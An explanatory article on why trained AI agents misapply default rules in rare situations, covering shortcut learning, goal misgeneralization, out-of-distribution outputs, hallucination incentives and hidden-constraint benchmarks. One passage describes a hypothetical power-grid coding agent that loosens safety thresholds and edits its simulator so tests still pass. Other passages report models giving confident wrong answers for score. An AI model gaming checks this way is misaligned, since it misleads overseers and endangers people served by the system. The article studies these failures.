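# How trained AI agents act in rare situations: default rules, missing context and unsafe "optimal" choices

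## What default rules, edge conditions and missing context are

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions, such as a route, a steering angle or a line of code. Its rule for choosing them is called its *policy*, which developers usually produce by training on many examples instead of writing it out. Trained agents tend to do well in situations that resemble their examples. In rare situations, they often keep applying the rule that worked elsewhere, and the result can look absurd or dangerous to anyone who knows the setting.

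In December 2017, for example, while the Skirball Fire burned beside a Los Angeles freeway, navigation apps sent some drivers into neighbourhoods that were on fire and under evacuation orders. LAist's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017) suggested that the apps may have routed drivers there because the streets were empty and nobody had given the apps the borders of the evacuation zone. Waze then marked about 150 road segments as closed, according to the trade publication Carrier Management (2017), though the speed of the fires made this hard.

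Choosing empty streets works well on most days. Such a rule is a *heuristic default*, a simple rule or standard response that an agent falls back on when little of what it has learned applies to the situation. The fire was an *edge condition*, a situation rare in, or absent from, the experience behind the rule. The evacuation order was *domain context*, a fact that a competent person on the spot takes for granted and that determines which action is right. The route into the fire may still have been *optimal* for the app, in the narrow sense that it scored highest by the app's own objective and estimates.

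### What an average does to a rare case

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. To train one, a developer runs a batch of examples through it, computes a loss for each output (a number for how bad it was) and nudges the adjustable numbers in the direction that lowers the average loss. Then comes the next batch. In reinforcement learning, where the agent acts and receives a numerical reward, the nudges raise average reward instead. Either way the target is an average, and an average weights each kind of situation by how often it occurs. If an edge condition makes up a fraction p of the examples, then

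average loss = (1 − p) × (loss in ordinary cases) + p × (loss in the edge condition).

Suppose there are 100,000 examples, one of them an edge condition, and every mistake counts as a loss of 1. Rule A, which is simple, gets the 99,999 ordinary cases right and the edge condition wrong, for an average loss of 0.00001. Rule B gets the edge condition right, but its extra complexity makes it get two ordinary cases wrong. Its average loss is 0.00002, so training favours Rule A.

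If each of Rule B's mistakes costs $10 and Rule A's single failure costs $10 million, Rule A costs an average of $100 per case and Rule B costs $0.0002. The loss doesn't reflect this difference because it counts every mistake equally. A developer could weight mistakes in the loss by their dollar cost, which would reverse the ranking, but only if somebody had thought of the failure and priced it.

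A rare failure is hard to learn from even when its penalty is set correctly. With batches of 1,000 examples, about 99 batches in 100 would not contain the edge condition at all, and the hundredth would produce a very large update. Liu and Feng (2022) analyze this problem for driving in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. If only a share ρ of the data carries any useful signal, an estimate of the training update from all the data has at least 1/ρ times the variance of one that counts only the useful share. For safety-critical events on the road, they suggest a ρ of around one in a million. The 1/ρ factor assumes that the typical size of an update does not depend on whether the event was critical, which they expect to hold mainly early in training.

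Developers can train a system to reduce its worst losses instead of its average loss. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) describes a driving system that learned only from the worst losses in each batch. It became safer in rare events but performed somewhat worse in common ones. This reverses the earlier choice between Rule A and Rule B. The method can learn from a rare event only if the event appears in the training data and its loss is among the worst in its batch.

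Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained an agent for 300,000 episodes to keep a simulated humanoid body standing, and it still fell in about one episode in 110,000. To be confident that a failure rate is below some small ε, a tester needs at least 1/ε trials. If one at-fault crash outweighs 100 million good miles, a car company has to drive 100 million miles to find out whether the car is worth deploying. To reduce the testing needed, the researchers learned from earlier, clumsier versions of the agent which starting positions led to falls, then tested the finished agent from those positions. For the median agent, this found a failure in 33 episodes. The method works only if the finished agent fails in ways that resemble its earlier failures.

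A failure that occurs once in 100,000 queries will probably not appear in a test of 1,000 queries, but will appear about 10,000 times in a billion queries in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) could predict such failures from small samples, for query volumes up to a thousand times larger than the ones they tested.

### Shortcut learning

Rarity explains why a flawed rule can survive training, but not which flawed rule the network learns. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the standard reference on that question. It argues that many apparently separate failures of neural networks all arise because a network uses whichever cue is enough to get the training examples right, even if its developers had a different cue in mind. Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut. It does well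 on standard tests but fails when conditions change.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a three-layer network trained to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those pictures: the network could go by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position. Nothing in the pictures marked shape as the right one, and the network learned position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing once the experimenters broke the link between object and position.

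The rearranged pictures were *out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs*, meaning they were unlike the training data. An ordinary test set, which developers draw at random from the same pool as the training set, cannot distinguish between the three rules, so a high score on it is weak evidence about which rule a network has learned. Similarly, networks that recognise cows in a pasture can miss them on a beach, because grass was a good enough sign of "cow" in the training photographs.

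Training also favours easy cues. Geirhos and colleagues explain that the usual classification loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor that works, and that the usual optimisation methods favour simple functions. More photographs do not reliably help, because cows stand on grass in large collections too. Changing the network's design sometimes helps. For example, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, would not have learned the position shortcut.

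All of this predates today's language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, but they take shortcuts too. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on how such models reason. In one, models doing arithmetic treated operations as if their order did not matter, which worked on fixed templates but failed when the experimenters shuffled the premises. In another, models facing distracting text guessed whatever looked plausible. Further training led them to retrieve the intermediate facts one by one instead, so a default of this sort can change, given the right examples. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) tests reasoning models by removing the hint or loophole and checking whether the answer still passes.

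### Where the context goes missing

When an agent acts on a bad default, it helps to ask where the deciding fact went missing. It may be missing from the input, which is everything the agent receives at the moment of acting, including its instructions. If LAist's explanation is right, the navigation apps had this problem. Nobody had sent them the evacuation line, and better routing could not have made up for that. Fixing this kind of failure requires someone to supply the missing fact or build an agent that asks for it.

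The gap can also lie in the training data. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a small grid where apples earned a point, collisions with monsters lost one, and shields gave protection but no points. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present for that long, so gathering shields made sense throughout. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept gathering shields when it could have been gathering apples. The agent could see the whole grid, so its input was complete, but it lacked experience of a world without monsters. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had that experience and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

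The last place is the objective. Developers can rarely measure what they want, so the agent optimises a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains a power grid's software and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Even if it knew exactly what the thresholds were for, that knowledge would not change its score.

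Real incidents can involve more than one gap. LAist noted that Waze let users report dangers on the road but did not always change the route to avoid them. Adding a fact to a system does not improve its choices if the rule for choosing gives that fact no weight.

### The qualification problem

Writing down all the missing facts is impractical, because a full list of the conditions under which an action succeeds would be too long. The Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy described this obstacle, the *qualification problem*, in *Circumscription* (1980). Crossing a river by rowboat, for example, requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Even if those conditions are added to the rule, somebody will think of another.

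McCarthy illustrated this with a puzzle, *Missionaries and Cannibals*, in which six people must cross a river in a boat that seats two. An uncooperative solver proposes walking to a bridge upstream, since nothing in the puzzle excludes one. If you rule out bridges, he suggests a helicopter. If you tell him the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

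McCarthy's solution was to make the default explicit. A boat works unless something prevents it, and the reasoner assumes that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the known facts. If the reasoner then learns of a leak, it withdraws the conclusion that the boat works. Logicians call this non-monotonic reasoning, because an extra premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary deduction. McCarthy noted that convention guarantees there are no other obstacles in a puzzle, but that the same assumption is only a conjecture at a real river. He did not think probabilities could replace this kind of reasoning, because people settle on the normal reading before possibilities such as bridges and sea monsters even occur to them.

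Every agent needs defaults, because acting at all requires assuming that most of what could go wrong has not. The difficulty with trained policies is getting them to drop a default when it no longer applies. McCarthy's rule includes the exception "unless something prevents it", but a network that learned to sort by position has no such clause. Whether it drops its default when given a new fact depends on whether training ever rewarded doing so.

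Marklund and colleagues prove a result about objectives that resembles the qualification problem. In their model, a very capable agent maximises a fixed proxy reward that scores outcomes. The amount of information about the designer's wishes that the proxy must contain for the result to be safe grows with the product of two quantities, which are roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome and the number of safe outcomes the designer must list before one turns out to be attainable. For a coding agent, they suggest this could reach millions or billions of terabytes. A designer can patch any single failure after spotting it, but cannot list them all in advance. The theorem makes the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. A second version relaxes this for clusters of similar outcomes, and they argue that the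 amount of information required is still prohibitive. The strongest objection is that human preferences are surely more regular than either version allows.

### Incompetence and misdirected competence

An agent outside its training distribution can stop functioning, or it can competently pursue the wrong goal. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) call the first failure capability misgeneralisation and the second goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates the second with an agent that still avoids obstacles but navigates to the wrong place.

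Shah and colleagues produced both failures in a single agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, in a world where an expert bot showed the way. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot past every obstacle and lost points, scoring worse than if it had stood still. The reward had been correct throughout training. The agent could also observe its falling score, which was a form of *corrective feedback*, meaning information during training or use that shows an action was wrong or what to do instead. The agent had never needed to act on that signal, and it did not do so here.

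The distinction affects which fixes make sense. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and then scoring them. Better predictions should reduce failures caused by incompetence, but if the scoring is wrong, they make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong thing.

Outside the laboratory, it is often hard to tell whether an agent is pursuing a wrong goal or is simply incompetent. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that this is partly because pursuing a wrong goal may itself lead to incompetence. Repeating the same task can help somewhat to distinguish the two. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) typically ran each task at least 30 times and split the errors into bias, the part that stays the same on every run, and variance, the part that changes. The longer the models reasoned or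 acted, the larger the share of variance. A fixed default rule should show up as bias, so some failures on long tasks may not come from a stable rule. The frontier models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are now well behind the best.

The eight cases below range from experiments to cases from hospitals, city streets and company servers. Researchers controlled the training in the experiments, so they can explain much of why an agent failed. In the other settings, the stakes are higher and the causes are harder to isolate. Each case gives evidence about the agent's default, the context it lacked, the correction it received and the result of an attempted fix.

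## What a neural network outputs on unfamiliar inputs

A network that sorts photographs into ten classes has to output something even when a photograph looks like nothing in its training data, and training never corrects it on such inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often drift towards a constant. That constant is close to the best single answer the network could give without seeing the input, which the paper calls the *optimal constant solution* (OCS). The OCS is a heuristic default that a developer can calculate in advance, whereas many researchers had expected outputs on unfamiliar inputs to be erratic and overconfident.

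### The optimal constant solution

Suppose a network had to give the same output, f, for every input. The best choice of f is the one with the lowest average loss over the N training examples:

OCS = the f that minimises (1/N) × [L(f, y₁) + L(f, y₂) + … + L(f, y_N)]

Here L is the loss, y₁ is the correct answer for the first example, y₂ for the second, and so on. The inputs do not appear in the formula, so the OCS depends only on the loss and on how often each answer occurs in the training data.

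Kang and colleagues tested three losses. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. Its optimal constant solution (OCS) is the share of each class in the training data, so ten equally common classes get 10% each. Mean squared error penalises the squared gap between a predicted number and the true one, and its OCS is the average of the training answers. Gaussian negative log-likelihood is used for networks that predict a number and a margin of error. Its OCS is the average training answer, with a margin as wide as the spread of those answers.

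They trained networks on eight datasets, including photographs of objects and animals, medical images of skin, pictures of faces, and Amazon reviews. They then tested the networks on less familiar material, such as sketches in place of photographs, blurred faces, and skin images from patients in other countries. To score how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a second, simpler model to distinguish test inputs from training inputs. The score was the average probability this model assigned, across the test inputs, to an input being from the test set. It is 0.5 if the model cannot tell the two sets apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

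The higher the score, the closer the outputs came to the OCS. This held for all three losses, for images and text, and for different network designs. In the networks that predicted a margin of error, the margin grew, which rules out the simpler explanation that outputs just shrink towards zero. A classifier with ten equally common classes can't distinguish the two explanations, because its outputs would be 10% for each class under both.

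Kang and colleagues point out a weakness in the score. A test set containing only one familiar kind of training image is easy to tell apart from the full training set, even though the network should handle it well. The result for Amazon reviews should also be read with some caution. To make the shift larger, they kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident about inputs they misclassify, even familiar ones.

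### Why the outputs drift

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming signal by adjustable numbers called weights, adds constants called biases, and passes the result through a simple function. The weighted part depends on the input, but the biases are the same for every input.

During training, the weights in the later layers become sensitive to the few patterns of signal that training inputs tend to produce. An unfamiliar input produces a signal that only partly matches those patterns, so multiplying it by the weights gives a smaller result. The next layer shrinks it further. By the last layers, little of the signal is left, so the output comes mostly from the biases.

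Kang and colleagues measured these steps by rotating handwritten digits and adding noise to small photographs. The signal in the later layers shrank as the rotation or noise increased. They also calculated what a network would output if the signal reaching a late layer were zero, leaving only the constants. This output was close to the OCS. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a different analysis, which treats a prediction as a sum of contributions from training. Unfamiliar inputs receive only weak or ambiguous contributions.

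It is less clear why the biases should add up to the OCS. For a simplified network with two classes and one bias at the end, Kang and colleagues prove that the bias depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. The bias approximates the OCS if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set, but the proof does not show that they do.

### Choosing a default through the loss

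Since the OCS depends on the loss, a developer can try to choose a loss that makes the default a safe one. Kang and colleagues gave an agent a reward of +1 for classifying an image correctly, −4 for classifying it wrongly and 0 for abstaining. A network predicted the reward for each option, and the agent took the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally likely classes, the average value of picking any one class without looking is

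0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

Abstaining is worth 0. As images become less familiar, the predicted rewards drift towards these averages and the agent abstains more often, although nobody wrote a rule for detecting unfamiliar images. The result depends on the penalty. If a wrong answer costs only 0.05, a blind guess is worth

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.05) = +0.055,

and the default is to guess. The switch comes at a penalty of one ninth of a point.

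In tests on four image datasets, this agent abstained more as the images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy almost never abstained, since its training labels always named a class. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the ordinary classifier fell further behind as the images became less familiar.

A third agent used an ordinary classifier and abstained whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Kang and colleagues had adjusted its confidence using the unfamiliar test data, which a developer would not normally have, and they treated its reward as an upper limit. The reward-predicting agent came fairly close to that limit. The third agent's success also means that an ordinary classifier's outputs can contain enough information for an agent to abstain well, if a developer adds a rule for using it.

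The same rewards can produce a dangerous default when one class dominates. Consider a screening system whose training cases are 99% harmless. Calling a case harmless without looking at it is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−4) = +0.95,

which is much better than abstaining. The penalty that made the ten-class agent cautious now makes "harmless" the default. Abstaining wins only if missing a harmful case costs more than 99 points.

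An ordinary classifier trained on these cases has the same default. Suppose it adds a bias and a signal to get a score, where zero means even odds and each extra point multiplies the odds of "harmless" by about 2.7. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to a bias of 4.6. If a familiar harmful case produces a signal of −9, the score is −4.4 and the classifier gives "harmful" a probability of about 99%. If an unfamiliar harmful case produces a tenth of that signal, the score is 3.7 and the classifier gives "harmless" a probability of about 98%, so the output looks like that of a routine harmless case.

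Even a well-chosen default of abstaining protects people only if something safe happens next, such as a doctor reviewing the scan. A system that has to act at every moment needs a different safe action. (The section on coding agents discusses agents that ask a person.)

### Where the pattern fails

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. The first is adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters slightly so that a network gets them wrong. When handwritten digits were altered this way, the network's outputs moved away from the OCS and its internal signals grew, possibly because the attack pushes the input towards patterns that the weights respond to strongly.

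The second exception involved a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its outputs approached the OCS when the researchers blurred the faces, but moved away from it, toward higher ages, as they added more speckled noise. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise triggered a learned shortcut. An input can be very unfamiliar overall and still contain a cue that the network responds to strongly.

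An older result seems to contradict this pattern. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLUs, very common components that turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides its input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score changes linearly with the input. If you multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region. The class whose score rises fastest there then gains an ever larger lead, and its probability approaches 100%. They prove this for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes have exactly the same slopes.

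The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Hein and colleagues typically had to multiply random noise by about 8 to get 99.9% confidence. Most of the resulting inputs were no longer valid images.

Their measurements on ordinary images are more useful for comparing the two papers. The same network had an average confidence of 95% in its top class on familiar photographs and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belonged to none of its classes. The OCS would give 10%. The network's confidence had therefore moved towards the OCS, as Kang and colleagues describe, but only by a small part of the distance, and it was still far too high.

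Hein and colleagues tried to reduce this overconfidence by filling half of each training batch with noise images and penalising confidence on them and on the similar images that drew the highest confidence. Confidence fell from 82.5% to 10% on new noise, and to 26% on house numbers, without making the network less accurate on familiar photographs. But on photographs from a related dataset with 100 other classes, confidence was 76% both before and after. The network had learned a safe response to noise that did not carry over to unfamiliar things that looked like ordinary photographs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes changing the network instead, by adding an extra class that is guaranteed to score highest on inputs far from the training data.

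Layer normalisation is a step that rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that, in idealised networks of infinite width, a single such step keeps the average output within a fixed limit on any input. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit.

Ziomek and colleagues also trained ordinary-sized networks to predict a structural property of small proteins, then tested them on larger proteins. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average, networks with layer normalisation scored 0.50 and those without scored 0.31. They acknowledge that a bounded output can still be wrong and that continuing a trend would sometimes be right.

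*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of behaviour directly. The researchers trained a small network to square numbers between −3 and 3, then gave it 200. It returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000 because it had continued in a straight line. In their account, this happens to networks with few inputs, no normalisation and no limit on the output. Networks with many inputs and normalisation, or whose outputs are probabilities, tend towards a constant instead. This does not fully explain the result of Hein and colleagues, because a probability limited to 100% can still get stuck at that value.

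Rocha and colleagues add that a constant output can be the more dangerous of the two failures, because a plausible middling answer attracts less suspicion than an absurd one. In the screening system above, a person might notice a risk score of 5,000 but overlook a wrong "harmless", because that is the usual result.

### How language models answer unfamiliar questions

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples or rewards that show how it should respond. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that fine-tuning sets the default. Some fine-tuning questions concern facts that the model did not learn in pretraining, so it cannot recall the answers. It can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually get,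 and it later gives that kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions. The default is again a best blind guess, but calculated only over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small model by current standards, using multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one version of the fine-tuning data, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, they were always B or C. As new questions became more unfamiliar, the first model came closer to choosing evenly among the four letters, and the second came closer to splitting its choices between B and C.

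In a trivia experiment, one model learned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and then gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. A control model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but on randomly chosen questions. It also said "I don't know", but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. To produce the first model's pattern, the "I don't know" answers therefore had to be attached to questions that the model could not answer.

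The same team repeated the abstention experiment with reinforcement learning, giving +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. A blind guess among four options has an expected reward of 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75. On unfamiliar questions, the model increasingly guessed when abstaining also scored −3, which made guessing the better choice, and increasingly abstained when abstaining scored 0.

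Longer answers are harder to reward because somebody has to check every fact. Developers often use a second network, called a reward model, to score answers, but it also has a default output on unfamiliar inputs. If its unfamiliar training examples mostly had high scores, it will give high scores to claims it cannot assess, which encourages the first network to make up facts. Kang and colleagues built a more conservative reward model by training it on text from the same base model, whose answers on unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong and so had low scores. In plot summaries of films and books, 80% of the facts were true after training with this reward model, compared with 54% for a standard one and 45% for fine-tuning on examples alone. For biographies, the figures were 64%, 53% and 47%.

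These models performed narrow tasks. Kang and colleagues note that many real questions are partly familiar, and their account does not describe these cases well.

### Rewards for "I don't know" in 2025 and 2026

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply similar arithmetic to the tests developers use to compare models. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

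They propose telling the model in each question how confident it must be to answer. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points, so that answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. A threshold of 80% gives a penalty of 4 points, the same as in the image experiment. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

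Several groups have since used such rewards in training, with mixed results. In *TruthRL* (2025), a two-level reward that scored abstaining no higher than a wrong answer soon reduced abstention almost to zero. Rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer preserved it. *KARL* (2026) found that the same three rewards can lead a model to abstain on everything.

The cause is the training method, which samples several responses to each question and compares each response's score with the group's average. If the group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions always score above average. Once every response is an abstention, they all score the same, so the model has nothing further to learn from. The blind-guess calculation gives the best default for a given set of rewards, but it does not guarantee that training will limit that default to unfamiliar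 questions.

One response is to adjust the reward for abstaining during training, using the model's repeated attempts at a question to estimate its confidence. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this without losing accuracy, but beat the fixed three-level reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave "I don't know" the same full reward as a correct answer, so a model could get the maximum reward by always abstaining. But the training also penalised departures from the original model's behaviour, and the model abstained mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

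Deployed models still differ widely in what they do when they lack an answer. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. The June blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) lists rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 28% for GLM-5.2. In November, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported 4.2% for a then-unreleased Google model on an updated version of the test. A model could reach 0% by never answering, so the rate means little without a measure of accuracy. The Google model's rate was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

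## Walk or drive to the car wash: language models and unstated constraints

A language model can fall back on a default even when every word of a question is familiar. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). But he needed to drive, because the car had to be at the car wash to be washed there.

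Walking 50 metres is sensible for almost any other errand, so it is a natural default heuristic. The missing context is that the car has to be at the car wash. People leave such facts out of their questions and could never list them all, a difficulty known as the qualification problem.

Four days later, Wunderlich reported in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 42 of the 53 recommended walking on a single attempt. Over ten more attempts each, five models answered "drive" every time, 33 never did, and the other 15 varied. The reasons in the wrong answers were much the same: the distance is short, and walking saves fuel and is better for the environment.

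Some right answers were no better reasoned than the wrong ones. Two models from Perplexity recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the ten later attempts, one of the two made the same argument every time but concluded "walk". An answer of "drive" is therefore weak evidence that a model has accounted for the need to bring the car.

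### How distance affects the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much the need for the car affects the answer. They used seven open models, which anyone can download and run, so they could read off the probability of each answer directly. They combined the two probabilities into a decision score:

s = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive")

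Zero means even odds, and each extra point multiplies the odds of "walk" by about 2.7.

The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and asked about a car wash and a coffee shop. For the coffee shop, the right answer depends on the distance, so the score should start high and fall. For the car wash, driving is right at any distance, so the score should stay below zero.

In all seven models, the car wash score instead fell with distance, much as the coffee score did. The hidden constraint lowered the curve by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 points, depending on the model. Six of the seven models still preferred walking in all six phrasings of a question that put the car wash 100 metres away.

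At 10 metres, Qwen3.5-27B's score for the coffee shop was 6.1, or odds of about 450 to 1 in favour of walking. Its score for the car wash was 2.4, or about 11 to 1. The constraint cut the odds by a factor of 40, but they still favoured walking. The shortest distance tested at which they favoured driving was 1 kilometre.

Whether a model answered correctly depended on the strength of its default as well as the weight it gave to the constraint. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model to get the car wash right, had a much weaker bias towards walking to begin with (0.9 for the coffee shop at 10 metres). The constraint shifted its curve by 2.5 points, hardly more than the 2.4 for Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen3-4B had the largest shift, 10.1 points, but it started from 26.7 and still favoured walking.

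The curves for a petrol station and a tyre shop had similar shapes. Even GPT-OSS-120B slightly preferred walking to a tyre shop 10 metres away to replace a flat tyre. Other constraints had a bigger effect. Four of six models chose correctly at every distance when asked whether to carry a heavy purchase home, and five of six chose correctly at every price when a cheaper shop could not provide the service.

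The models wrote no reasoning before these answers, so the scores measure an immediate preference. This matters because the failures typically came from smaller models or from models with "thinking" switched off, as the scientist Chris Hay pointed out when interviewed in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*. Li and colleagues' two larger tests included bigger models, some of which reason before they answer.

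### Five kinds of hidden constraint

The Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) consists of 500 prompts about everyday choices. In 142 of them, an attractive cue such as a short distance or a low price conflicts with an unstated requirement. Another 141 are versions rewritten to remove the requirement, and the rest are variants and controls. Li and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on 14 models.

Where the requirement applied, the models did worst on presence constraints, meaning that some object has to be at the destination. They got 61.5% of these right on average, with a range from 29% for Llama 4 Scout to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The averages for the other kinds were between 82% and 93%:

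- capability (nobody can carry a sofa home on foot): 91%
- validity (a car with a flat tyre is not fit to drive): 93%
- scope (a petrol station does not repair tyres): 84%
- procedure (the shop has already closed): 82%

Accuracy also rose as the cue got weaker. In 19 scenarios that each had three versions of the same cue, it averaged 70% with the strongest version and 84% with the weakest.

The models did worse on the rewritten prompts, where no hidden requirement applied, getting 74% right compared with 84% on the originals. This suggests that some of their correct answers came from a general preference for the more demanding option. But the rewrites changed too much else to confirm this. One replaced a person who needed a clean car for a road trip with a person collecting a gift card for a friend's birthday. Also, a language model graded the answers, and its instructions described the constraint.

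Li and colleagues changed their conclusions as a result. In the first version of their paper, from March, they emphasised that no model answered more than 75% of the 500 prompts correctly in all ten attempts. In the revised version, they warn that this figure combines results from prompts with and without a constraint, so it does not measure how well models overcome a default.

### Missing a constraint and inventing one

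The revision adds a stricter test called CORE-100. It has 100 scenarios, each with an Active version, in which a hidden constraint rules out the shortcut, and a Removed version, in which one changed fact makes the shortcut the better choice. Both versions have the same goal and the same two options, and their lengths differ by at most two words. In a hypothetical pair, someone must choose whether to walk or drive to collect a parcel from a nearby shop. The parcel weighs 90 kilograms in the Active version and 2 kilograms in the Removed version.

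In each version, at least four out of five human raters had to prefer the same action, and that action had to differ between the two versions. Two auditors checked that only the intended fact differed. In July 2026, the researchers ran every prompt seven times on ten models, some of which, such as GPT-5.4, already had successors.

They scored each model by its *selectivity*:

S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often the model chooses the more demanding action, such as fetching the car, when the constraint applies. p_R is how often it does so when the constraint does not apply. A perfect model has p_A = 1 and p_R = 0, so S = 1. A model that always fetches the car has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so S = 0, even though it would get full marks on a test made up only of Active versions.

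GPT-5.4 chose the demanding action in 91.6% of its Active answers. In the Removed versions it chose the shortcut, which was now correct, 69.4% of the time, so it chose the demanding action the other 30.6%. Its selectivity was therefore

S = 0.916 − 0.306 = 0.610.

Its most common answer changed with the fact in 63 of the 100 pairs. It chose the demanding action both times in 29 pairs and the shortcut both times in the other eight.

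| | Missed a constraint that applied (1 − p_A) | Applied a constraint that did not (p_R) | Selectivity (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.7% | 11.7% | 0.876 |
| *Human raters* | 3.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.6% | 12.1% | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 16.7% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 18.4% | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 22.6% | 0.714 |
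| Qwen3-32B | 9.9% | 24.9% | 0.652 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.6% | 23.7% | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 30.6% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 19.6% | 39.4% | 0.410 |

All ten models applied constraints that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, so it would rank first in a test that used only the Active versions, but it ranks fourth on selectivity.

The human raters also applied constraints that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro had slightly higher selectivity than the raters, but the gap is too small to mean much. The raters' score is also inflated, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to decide which scenarios to keep. A new group of people would probably disagree with the answer key more often.

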